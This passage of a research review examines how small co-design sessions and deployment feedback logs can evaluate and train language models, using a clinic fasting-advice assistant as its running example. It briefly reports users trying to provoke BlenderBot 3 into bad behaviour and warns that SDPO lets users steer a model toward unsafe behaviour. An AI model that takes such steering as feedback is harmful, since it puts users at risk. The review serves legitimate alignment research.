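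| Severity | Participant: minor. Nurse: serious, because the clinic may have to repeat the test |
| Applies to | All patients with this fasting test |
| Consent | Evaluation and training; participant may withdraw before training begins |

The row for other input shows that the assistant had no clinic document to work from, so the developer should respond to this correction by first adding the clinic's instructions to the input or training the assistant to search for them. The researcher should also keep the two severity ratings separate. If the researcher recorded only the patient's rating, a dangerous error would go into the data as a small one.

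### Deciding together what counts as a failure

The letter shows whether breakfast is allowed, but not whether a correct answer is too curt or whether the assistant should explain the reason for fasting. In an ordinary usability test, the team decides such questions alone. In co-design, the people affected by the decisions help make them, and they can do so before anyone labels an output.

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) sets out this approach for speech systems. Language communities define what counts as correct, and developers build labels and performance measures from those definitions. The communities write the annotators' instructions and the consent templates, and keep the right to withdraw their recordings. They may also decide that a system should not recognise or record certain speech. A developer who collects ratings of transcripts would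 be unlikely to learn this, because the community would object to any transcript of that speech, however accurate.

Discussion can also expose faults in the labelling scheme. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes annotation workshops in English and Spanish that used "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish it came across as "crimen pasional", a phrase that has historically been used to excuse the killing of women. If annotators had received the translated scheme without discussing it, the same category could have meant different things in the two languages, and collecting more labels would not have corrected the problem.

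Once participants agree on what they want, they can write model answers or rules. Petridis and colleagues found that some rules people write apply to every reply, such as a 20-word limit, while others apply only under some condition. The clinic's group might write: "When a patient asks about food before a test, give the fasting time from the clinic's instructions. If you can't find it, tell the patient to call." This rule covers many conversations that none of the participants had, and a nurse can read it and object to it.

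Participants may disagree about what the assistant should say. Patients may want a one-line answer, while nurses want to add a warning about medicines. A conditional rule can sometimes satisfy both, such as giving the time first and adding the warning if the patient mentions taking any medicines. Otherwise, the clinic has to decide who has the final say, and on medical safety this can hardly be a majority of patients. The record should still show the disagreement, because a single preference pair makes a four-to-three split look unanimous.

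Co-design is hard for people who are new to it. The university team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts, to revise the criteria that a second language model would use to score the chatbot. The experts kept losing track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. They could see the scores that the draft criteria produced, but they couldn't change the wording and see how the scores changed, so most of their revisions were small. One expert suggested live editing, which would also have let them check whether the scoring model applied a revision as they intended.

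### Projects that changed a model

Few projects have used this kind of material to change a model and measured the effect. Most of those that changed a model's behaviour did so by adding rules to its prompt, the text it receives before each reply, without changing its parameters. This needs no training set, and participants can try out a new rule within seconds.

The 14 people who tested ConstitutionMaker worked at a large technology company and had some experience writing prompts. Each spent 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes with a simpler version that showed one reply at a time and left them to write the rules themselves. They produced 95 rules with the full tool, an average of 6.78 per chatbot, compared with 4.42 with the simpler version. They also felt that the rules they wrote with the full tool guided the chatbot better, rating it 5.79 out of seven and the simpler version 4.0.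 No independent judges compared the resulting chatbots, so the only evidence that they behaved better is the participants' own impressions. The researchers had also encouraged participants to aim for ten rules, so the counts are a poor guide to how many they would have written without that encouragement.

*Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach with 25 counselling experts, but also brought in outside judges. The experts created simulated patients for novice counsellors to practise on. Each expert described a patient, talked to GPT-4 playing that patient and commented on its replies. A language model turned the comments into rules, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation. The experts produced 123 rules, with a median of five per patient.

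The experts rated the patients with rules 0.80 points more authentic, on a seven-point scale, than patients based on the description alone, but they knew which patient contained their rules. When five of them judged other people's patients from transcripts without knowing which version they were reading, the difference fell to 0.31. Some of the drop may reflect differences in taste rather than bias, since several experts wanted a patient who actively seeks advice, while others wanted one who only shares feelings. The blind judges still preferred the patients with rules on four of the six measures. This is the best evidence among these projects that a small group's critiques can improve a language model's output.

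The model did not always follow the written rules. In pilot tests, 55 of 276 replies broke a rule or didn't fit the conversation. Some applied a rule in the wrong situation, for example by showing hesitation when nobody had offered encouragement. Louie and colleagues added a step that turns the rules into yes/no questions, checks which of them apply, and rewrites any reply that fails. In 40 difficult cases, experts judged that this step improved rule-following in 35% and worsened it in 5%. A clinic would need a similar check, because a fasting rule applied to the wrong test could make a patient fast unnecessarily.

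The university team did fine-tune its chatbot, but it struggled to collect enough session data. It first hoped to record real consultations with teachers, but gave up because recording might have damaged the trust those consultations depended on. It then staged conversations with four volunteers, but these needed too much cleaning. Finally it built a simulated teacher, and 18 experts typed more than 130 conversations with it. The team judged these too few and too similar for fine-tuning, so it had a language model generate 1,000 more in the same style. Nobody had time to evaluate the generated conversations before training. Szymanski and colleagues were studying how the team worked, and their account doesn't establish how much the experts' contributions improved the chatbot.

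In *The urban right to AI* (2026), workshop participants set criteria for judging a generative model's outputs, then compared outputs from the original model with those from a version fine-tuned by DPO. Most modestly preferred the fine-tuned version across six criteria, but two people who had joined after the workshops showed no clear preference. Two people are too few to prove much, though the pattern resembles the smaller effect that Louie and colleagues found with blind judges. Perhaps the workshops taught people to notice improvements that newcomers missed, or perhaps people rate something more favourably when they helped to make it. The second possibility is a good reason to have outsiders evaluate a co-designed model.

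Cabrera and colleagues measured the effect of failure reports most directly, though on an image classifier rather than a language model. They showed paid workers photographs in which the classifier had wrongly judged whether someone was wearing glasses, and collected 163 explanations of the errors. Ten people with experience of building AI systems looked for patterns in these explanations. Seven suspected that glasses with thin, clear or missing rims caused errors, and four suspected covered eyes. The researchers then collected 673 new images that matched the most common suspicions and retrained the classifier. At almost every size of training set, it did better than a version retrained with 644 new general images of people with and without glasses. The advantage shrank as the original training set grew.

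That project used the reports to decide what data to collect, rather than as labels. The clinic could do the same. If three participants have trouble with fasting, staff could write 300 questions and checked answers about different tests, instead of training repeatedly on three corrections. They would first have to test the assistant on more fasting questions, because failure reports come only from conversations that went wrong and can't show whether the assistant handles most such questions well.

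Other projects collect feedback but don't train a model on it. In the bachelor's thesis *Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice* (Delft University of Technology), Turgut (2025) studied how people from marginalised groups can correct what a model writes about them. Eight people with ADHD tried two feedback forms. One resembled those of current chatbots, while the other had guiding questions and let them select a passage and rewrite it. All eight found the second form easier for reporting wrong terms, and seven found it easier for reporting stereotypes. They also tended to supply a better description rather than only object.

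In the thesis, Turgut proposes turning these edits into preference pairs but does not test this on a model. Some participants weren't sure what the right answer was, and a form that requires a correction may push them to invent one.

### What a dozen participants can support

If each of the clinic's twelve participants produces ten labels, the team has 120, far fewer than the 33,000 ranked requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model. The 120 labels are also less informative than 120 labels from different people, because one person's reactions tend to resemble each other. A participant who dislikes exclamation marks, for example, will object to them each time they appear. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7,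 and the 120 labels estimate users' average opinion about as precisely as 32 labels from different people would.

Such a sample gives only a rough estimate of how common a problem is. If three of the twelve object to an answer, the share of all similar patients who would object could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%. The sample may also miss rare failures entirely. Mertsiotaki and colleagues note that usability studies commonly use five participants, and this works well for widespread problems. A fault that affects one person in three has an 87% chance of appearing at least once among five people. For a fault that affects one in twenty, the chance is 23% with five people and 46% with twelve.

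However, a single confirmed failure is enough for a test case. The clinic can ask every new version of the assistant the fasting question and check the answer against the letter. It doesn't matter how often the failure occurs, because the answer is wrong however many patients receive it. Small samples also work for written rules, since people can judge a rule on its merits rather than by the number of labels behind it.

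Fine-tuning can sometimes adapt a model to a narrow task. Chen and colleagues improved a model's programming with 78 examples, but a computer had tested the program in every example. The clinic might be able to fine-tune a model on appointment questions with carefully checked answers. It should not train a general reward model on 120 comparisons, which are too few to separate accuracy from length or tone. Generating a thousand variations doesn't solve this, because they add no feedback from new patients and may repeat the same omissions. The team should also keep some participants' material out of training, or it will test the model on preferences the model has already learned.

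### What sessions offer that logs do not

Sessions can reach people who would rarely appear in a log. For *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), two female researchers held six workshops in Urdu about a chatbot for menstrual health, where participants tried ChatGPT on a researcher's phone. The workshops led the team to put its chatbot on WhatsApp, give it a custom persona, make it handle Urdu written in Roman letters and mixed with English, and connect it to a locally checked collection of health information. None of this required training a model. A log of English conversations on a website would have been a poor place to look for these needs, because people who can't comfortably use a service leave little feedback on it.

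The usual complaint is that the tasks are artificial. The participant with the clinic's letter doesn't have a blood test in the morning, and nothing happens to her if she gets the answer wrong. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026) describes one remedy. Before workshops with 11 LGBTQ+ participants in Taiwan, the researchers collected participants' journal entries and old social media posts so that the chatbot could respond to their own experiences. The participants worked in groups of two or three, on tasks that took about 100 minutes in all. This approach makes the material more realistic, but it also takes more of participants' time and asks them to share more private material, which may put some people off.

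A session can also produce complaints that people would never have made on their own. Some of Turgut's participants thought the subtler of the two flawed responses wasn't bad enough to deserve feedback, but they filled in the form anyway. The university's experts had to pace themselves, and one could manage only two or three conversations at a time before the repetition became tiring. Participants may also say what they think the researcher in the room hopes to hear, and careful session design can reduce this but not eliminate it.

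These weaknesses matter less when the team uses sessions to discover and define failures than when it counts the labels as votes. Twelve sessions might reveal that patients don't know whether they may take their morning tablets with water, a question the clinic's letter didn't cover. The clinic could write an answer the same day, but it would have to look at everyday use to find out how many patients share the confusion.

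## What feedback from everyday use contains and how much models gain from it

The clinic's log covers every patient who talks to its assistant, but most never comment on the answers, and those who do may differ from the rest.

### Who gives feedback

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website, where adults in the United States could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any of its messages. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied the first three and a half months of conversations that people had agreed to share. They report that 31% of users rated at least one message and 19% of conversations contained a rating. But conversations averaged 23 messages, and users rated only about 4% of the bot's messages. BlenderBot 3 was built for open-ended chat, so rates might be quite different for an assistant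 used in a clinic, for example.

A low rate would do little harm if the people who rate resembled everyone else. Suppose that 1,000 patients use the clinic's assistant and 100 of them are dissatisfied. Dissatisfied patients have a 30% chance of leaving a rating, and satisfied patients have a 2% chance. The clinic receives 30 thumbs-down and 18 thumbs-up, so 62.5% of its ratings are negative although only 10% of its patients are unhappy. In general, the share of thumbs-down is

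dp / (dp + (1 − d)q)

where d is the share of dissatisfied patients, p is the chance that a dissatisfied patient leaves a rating, and q is the chance that a satisfied one does. With 10,000 patients, the clinic would have 480 ratings and the same wrong figure. It could work back to the true 10% if it knew p and q, but the log contains only the people who pressed a button.

Changes over time can also mislead the clinic. If a bigger button raises q from 2% to 6%, the share of ratings that are thumbs-down falls from 62.5% to about 36%, and the assistant appears to have improved even though the model hasn't changed.

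Selection bias also affects what a model learns. If only the patients who like short answers leave ratings, a model trained on those ratings will learn to write short answers for everyone.

### What ChatGPT's buttons let people say

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to learn who uses its feedback features and why. The researchers mostly recruited people who had already given feedback, so the percentages describe those people and not how common feedback is. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had done more than casually explore AI or data science tools before they tried ChatGPT. That partly reflects where the researchers advertised, which included forums for AI developers. Within the sample, daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely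 to write comments, though both associations were weak.

The most common form of feedback was pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which 76% had done. When users requested a second answer, ChatGPT displayed a question about whether it was better or worse than the first, and 63% had replied. Only 29% had written a comment.

The design of ChatGPT's feedback feature ruled out some kinds of feedback. People had to use ChatGPT before they could rate it, which excluded anyone affected only by other people's use of it. Users couldn't discuss an answer with each other when giving feedback, and they couldn't change a rating later. A patient who gave an answer a thumbs-up in the evening and learned at the clinic the next morning that she should have fasted could not have withdrawn her rating.

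OpenAI asked the public to report harms and risks, but the people who commented wrote mostly about performance. Their most common main motive was to contribute to AI development, and concern about social or ethical matters was the least common. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this largely to the design of the feedback features. They may be right, but many people in the sample were technically minded and might have cared most about performance whatever the design.

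About a third of the 78 respondents who had used none of these features hadn't known they could give feedback. ChatGPT has changed its feedback form since the survey. By May 2024, it was offering ready-made categories after a thumbs-down and sometimes asking users to choose between two answers.

### What BlenderBot 3's users taught it

Companies rarely publish their users' ratings, so Meta's release of data from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot no longer in use, is an unusually good record of what such feedback contains. The release covers more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, with identifying details removed.

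The researchers estimate that about 30% of users sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot into bad behaviour. The estimate depends on an automatic safety classifier and on a cut-off that they call relatively arbitrary. Much of the feedback from hostile users still looked genuine.

Xu and colleagues checked users' ratings by having three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample. The crowdworkers considered 82.5% of unrated messages good, compared with 89.7% of messages that users had liked, so a thumbs-up added little information. Users' complaints were more informative, but the crowdworkers still approved of 38% of the messages that users had marked as off topic and 53% of those marked as nonsensical. Either side could have been wrong in these cases, since users knew what they had meant to ask but crowdworkers may have read the replies more patiently.

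The researchers then trained reward models on the two sets of ratings and tested them on messages about which three crowdworkers agreed. A model trained on users' ratings matched the crowdworkers' verdict 80.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.0% when the researchers dropped users whose ratings too often contradicted a model's predictions. This method removes pranksters, but it could also remove someone who keeps noticing an error that most people miss.

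A model trained on about a quarter as many ratings, all from crowdworkers, reached 88.8% accuracy. The test favours that model because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers. Adding the cleaned user ratings to the crowdworkers' ratings raised accuracy to 89.2%, a small gain.

Training a three-billion-parameter version of the chatbot directly on users' ratings brought no clear benefit. Training a reward model on those ratings first, then using it to label the messages nobody had rated, helped more. By the main reward model's estimate, the share of good replies rose from 83.3% to 85.1% with the direct method and to 89.5% with the added labels. However, a reward model trained this way scores conversations with people who don't rate according to the tastes of those who do.

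The finished chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Its training combined users' feedback with crowdworkers' ratings and existing safety data, so users' feedback accounts for only part of the improvement.

### Reply length and mood as labels

Users who never press a feedback button still give implicit feedback through the length of their replies, whether they sound pleased or annoyed, and when they close the window. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to turn this behaviour into labels, using 3.1 million of BlenderBot's messages.

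Under one rule, a chatbot's message counted as good if the user replied at all. Another rule required a reply of at least 20 words, and others required a reply of at least five words that a separate program classified as positive or joyful. For each rule, a classifier learned to predict the label from the conversation up to that point. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one. This changed which reply the user saw without changing the chatbot's parameters.

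Crowdworkers preferred the replies chosen for length in 43% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 31%, with the rest tied. They preferred replies chosen for joy to ordinary ones by 36.5% to 27%. Choosing replies that would keep the person talking brought no benefit.

Selecting replies this way did have side effects. A language model judged 17% of the ordinary replies controversial, compared with 24.5% of those the classifier chose as likely to get any reply. The share of unfriendly messages rose from 9% to 12.5% under both that rule and the 20-word rule. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen messages may have provoked people into responding. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial messages to 8.5%, but they point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

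The same rules would work badly at the clinic. A patient who gets a clear fasting time has no reason to write 20 words, while a confused patient may write several paragraphs.

### Finding complaints and thanks in the log

More recent methods use the meaning of the user's next message. Most start by having a language model read the conversation and sort the user's messages into categories, such as rephrased requests, complaints and thanks. The prompt defines each category and may include examples.

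Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of nine signs of satisfaction, including gratitude and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, including requests for revision and complaints about missing detail. They adapted the list from earlier work in which GPT-4 had derived the signs from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The list can therefore carry over some selection bias from explicit feedback, because it reflects how users who give ratings express themselves.

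Sorting messages is difficult. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, where 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. GPT-4's kappa with human experts was 0.69 on satisfaction but only 0.50 on dissatisfaction, which was similar to the experts' agreement with each other. Liu and colleagues asked a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to find the feedback in whole conversations. About 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback, and it missed nearly two thirds of the messages that did contain feedback.

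The amount of feedback in a log depends on what researchers count. Several groups have used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. Shi and colleagues found feedback in 12.8% of its multi-turn conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified 26.5% of all user messages as renewed attempts with feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 of the conversations by hand and found feedback in the second message of 30.

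These figures don't all measure the same thing. The higher ones include refinements that don't clearly express displeasure, such as a request to label a chart's axis. Some follow-ups are also ambiguous. A patient who asks, "And can I have coffee?" may be asking a new question or pointing out that the first answer should have covered drinks.

Praise is much rarer. Jin and colleagues classified only 1.25% of messages as praise, about one for every 21 renewed attempts with feedback. The value of praise also depends on the website. On WildChat, people tended to praise answers to good, demanding requests. Liu and colleagues also studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations from a site where people test and compare models. There, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and the model should have refused many of them.

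For this reason, most researchers work with complaints. To turn a complaint into a preference pair, Shi and colleagues take the conversation up to the disappointing answer and mark that answer as worse. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example "precise and not too elementary", and writes a better answer with that summary in its instructions. The researchers also instruct it to keep the answer safe, since some users want harmful things. They published the resulting 20,281 pairs as the WildFeedback dataset.

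As a check, one study had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 500 sampled pairs. Unless GPT-4 was told what the user had wanted, it often preferred the answer written without knowledge of the user's complaint. Researchers later disagreed over whether results like this show a weakness in the feedback or in the judge.

### Rewriting the answers that people complained about

Jin and colleagues used WildChat to build two training methods, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). In both, a language model first uses a user's past conversations to write a "persona", a short description of the user's tastes, such as a preference for numbers and concrete evidence.

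In the method based on rewrites, a program finds messages in which the user tries again with feedback. The model uses that feedback to revise its previous answer, and the revision and the original form a preference pair. One filter discards pairs in which a reward model scores the revision below the original, and another removes pairs of poor overall quality. The researchers then train the model on the remaining pairs by DPO, with the persona in the input.

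The other method, which doesn't need a complaint, has the model write 64 answers to a request. A reward model that is given the persona scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. The model is then trained with a version of DPO that generates new pairs as the model changes.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B. To avoid copying OpenAI's models, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to replace ChatGPT's. As a result, the training data attaches users' complaints about ChatGPT's answers to answers those users never saw. If ChatGPT left the units out of a table and Llama included them, the complaint about units makes no sense.

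To test the results, the researchers held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model read each user's earlier history and judged whether that user would prefer the new model's answers or ChatGPT's original ones. The table also shows scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests without user history. All figures are win rates, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length.

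| Training | Held-back conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites from scratch, without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards that take the persona into account | 51.3% | 77.9% |

The trained models improved a great deal, but most of the improvement didn't depend on what users had said. Rewriting the answers from scratch raised the win rate on held-out conversations by 13.8 points, and using the feedback added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval, the feedback added only half a point. That makes sense if the feedback mostly teaches a model what particular people like, because AlpacaEval doesn't measure how well answers suit particular people.

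The filters mattered even more. Feedback-guided training gained about 23 points on the held-back conversations with the filters, but only about 2.5 without them. A reward model's scoring of answers therefore affected the result at least as much as the users' complaints did. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten.

Ten human judges preferred the RLHI models to the original Llama in 73% to 74% of comparisons. This confirms that the training worked, but it doesn't show that the feedback was responsible, because the judges didn't compare the RLHI models with models trained without the feedback.

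Jin and colleagues also reported better reasoning. They simulated users who pointed out the faulty step in each of 10,000 incorrect maths solutions but did not correct it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the simulated users relied on step-by-step judgments that human annotators had already made, so they located errors far more reliably than most users would.

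### Learning from the user's next message

RLHI needs a program to classify messages, a model to write revisions and a reward model to filter them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs none of these, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It relies on the fact that a model can often improve an answer once it is given the user's reaction.

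Suppose that the assistant tells the patient, "A light breakfast is fine", and she replies, "My letter says only water after 11 pm." The program gives the model her original question again, this time with her reply attached as a hint. It doesn't ask for a new answer. Instead, it goes through the old answer word by word and checks how likely the model now considers each one. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) For word number i, it computes

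Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)]

Here x is the conversation up to and including the question, o is the user's next message, and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ are the words of the answer so far. If adding the hint lowers the probability of "fine" from 60% to 3%, A is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, and training makes the word less likely. If the hint doesn't change a word's probability, A is zero and training doesn't push its probability up or down. Over many conversations, the model learns to answer without the hint as it would have answered with it.

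Penalizing individual words gives much finer feedback than a thumbs-down, which marks the whole answer as bad. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the largest penalties fall on words like "Hey" and "Quick", while neutral words are barely affected.

When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the values stay near zero, which keeps the model from learning from irrelevant text. Occasionally they are slightly positive, apparently because the model treats a change of subject as weak evidence that the answer was acceptable. If a patient believes the wrong advice about breakfast and then asks about parking, training could therefore make the model slightly more likely to give that advice again.

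For their main experiment, the researchers used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, containing about 50,000 answers that were followed by another user message. They also drew 14,000 conversations at random from WildChat to see whether the choice of conversations mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in both sets, so the trained models learned from reactions to other models' answers. The table shows some of the scores before and after training.

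| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |

The improvements are small apart from one large gain on AlpacaEval, and the smaller model got slightly worse at maths and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3 7B, improved by about one point on AlpacaEval. The method seems to work best when a model is capable enough to interpret the user's reaction. The results with random conversations are still encouraging, because they show only slight declines in performance even though nobody had removed the hostile or pointless conversations.

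The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to copy ChatGPT's logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the gains from SDPO didn't come from imitating ChatGPT.

SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's tastes reversed, the model's style reversed too. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that such fast adaptation is also a risk, because the method doesn't distinguish sincere users from those steering the model towards unsafe behaviour.

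It also can't detect whether the assistant could have known the answer, so a correction taken from the patient's letter can do the same harm as the nurse's unsupported edit.

### Is the feedback too noisy?

Liu and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion in a study designed to separate the benefit of user feedback from the benefit of learning from a stronger model. They took conversations in which the user had reacted negatively and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, answer the original request twice, once seeing only the request and once also seeing the rejected answer and the user's reaction. They then trained two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, to produce the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each set of answers. If the users' reactions contained useful information, the models trained on the second set should have done better.

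They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers to both.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, without the feedback | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, with the feedback | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
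| WildChat, without the feedback | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, with the feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The feedback helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and made no difference in the other. It hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its original score. Mistral still improved a lot there, but only because GPT-4o-mini wrote much better responses, and it would have improved more without the feedback.

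Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already spell out what the person wants, and that models trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. This is plausible because the training data paired the original request with an answer that also satisfied a wish the user voiced later, and the model was not given that later message. After training on enough examples like the pasta recipe, a model could start making dishes vegan when nobody has asked for that.

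Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the feedback was better than it looked, and that the usual way of judging answers hid its benefits. To show this, they needed errors with known corrections. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and maths, and had a second model introduce a small error into each in four different ways. For example, it removed the condition from a command for deleting inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every account. The second model also wrote a user comment explaining how to fix each error.

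A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then tried to fix the faulty answers with and without the comment. The large model fixed 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. The comment raised the small model's share from about 49% to 81%. Vaguer comments helped less. When the comment said only that something was wrong, the large model fixed 89.7% of the errors and the small one about 60%, which suggests that even a thumbs-down has some value if it is truthful.

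The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the large model's two attempts without seeing the comment. It chose the attempt made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. Some of those choices were reasonable, since both attempts had often fixed the error. But in the 205 cases where only the attempt with feedback had fixed it, Gemini chose that attempt just 54.6% of the time.

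The judge could spot the errors when it compared o3's original answers with the damaged copies, choosing the originals at least 96% of the time. But those pairs differed in only one small detail, whereas two rewritten answers differ in many ways. Attempts made without feedback contained a larger share of style changes, and the judge seems to have favored those changes. It also did worst on errors that the large model had been unable to find on its own. If a judge misses the same errors as a model, it will fail to recognize the corrections for which the model needed a user's help.

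This is a strong argument against trusting a model's unguided choice between two answers. It applies directly to one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, in which a reward model preferred the answer written with feedback only 19% of the time when it wasn't given the feedback, and 48% of the time when it was. The answers written with feedback had evidently met many of the users' wishes, but even when the reward model was given the feedback, it didn't prefer them overall.

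The judge's inability to recognise repairs explains the training results less well. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks from the same instructions, so this problem should presumably have lowered the feedback-trained models' scores on both, but they did well on MT-Bench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models. They showed that a model can use a comment to repair the answer it refers to, which is a different task from learning to give other people better answers. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they haven't tested it.

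Their evidence from real conversations is also weaker than their evidence from planted errors. On 1,000 real cases, the feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But a language model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and it agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors). Resolving a complaint doesn't always improve the answer, because some complaints are wrong, like the one based on last year's letter.

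The disagreement may be partly due to which feedback each group used. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed about half of the complaints because they reflected one person's taste. Liu and colleagues trained on whatever negative feedback their classifier found. The RLHI results fit this explanation. Training on feedback-guided rewrites beat training on rewrites from scratch when filters were used, but achieved very little without them. Jin and colleagues also gave their judge each user's history, which contained some evidence of what that person wanted.

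A clinic could test this on a small scale. It would first discard any patient complaint that a nurse couldn't confirm or that applied to only one patient. It would then train one copy of its assistant on answers rewritten using the remaining complaints and another on answers rewritten without them. Finally, it would ask both copies the same new questions about fasting and medicines and compare their replies with answers nurses had already checked, rather than have a language model judge them.

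## How participants adapt to what the researcher seems to want

The psychologist Martin Orne first defined these clues, which are known as demand characteristics. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (human–computer interaction), quote his definition, which includes rumours about the study, the setting, open and hidden instructions, the experimenter and, above all, the procedure itself. At the clinic, the clues might include the word "improved" in the invitation, a developer taking notes in the corner, or a moderator who asks "What should it have said?" only after wrong answers.

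### Helpful and unhelpful participants

In 1959, and again in an influential 1962 article, Orne described participants as active people with a stake in the outcome. He argued that they look for the study's purpose and often share the experimenter's hope that it will succeed. They want the time they gave up to have been useful, so they try to be good participants and supply the right results. Experimenters found that undergraduates would do almost anything asked of them, however boring, pointless or uncomfortable, because the students had knowingly put themselves under the experimenter's control.

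Some people instead resent the experimenter and try to prove the hypothesis wrong. *Demand Characteristics in UX Research*, an article for people who test products on users, adds two more types that psychologists described in 1972. The faithful participant follows the instructions to the letter, and the apprehensive participant worries about how the experimenter will judge her answers. This worry belongs in the same category as politeness and self-presentation.

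Even a participant who wants to help may make the labels too favorable or too harsh, depending on what she thinks would help. She may play down the mistake about breakfast if the moderator describes the assistant as much improved. If the moderator instead describes the session as a search for faults, she may criticize answers that would have satisfied her at home, as some of Turgut's participants may have done.

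Saying nothing about the purpose doesn't solve the problem, because participants who find no obvious clue will guess, as Dell and colleagues note, and then act on the guess. Different guesses may bias the feedback in different ways, and the team won't know what the guesses were.

### From a cue to a changed answer

A cue affects a label only if somebody reacts to it. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush (2023) distinguish between the cues in a study, the beliefs people form from them, and the effect of those beliefs on the results. Tabach (2026) draws on their work in *Can Humans Detect AI?* to describe three conditions: the participant must be aware of the hypothesis, want to comply with it, and have a strategy for doing so.

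People often fail to notice a cue. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German online experiment in which a note saying that AI had written a short text about nutrition barely changed how people rated it. But only about 42% of the people shown the note reported that a source had been mentioned, so the experiment is weak evidence about readers who noticed it. A spoken cue, such as a moderator introducing "our much improved version", is harder to miss.

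A participant who notices what the researcher seems to want may still not care. Motives vary from person to person, and researchers rarely measure them, so motivation is the condition they know least about in any particular session.

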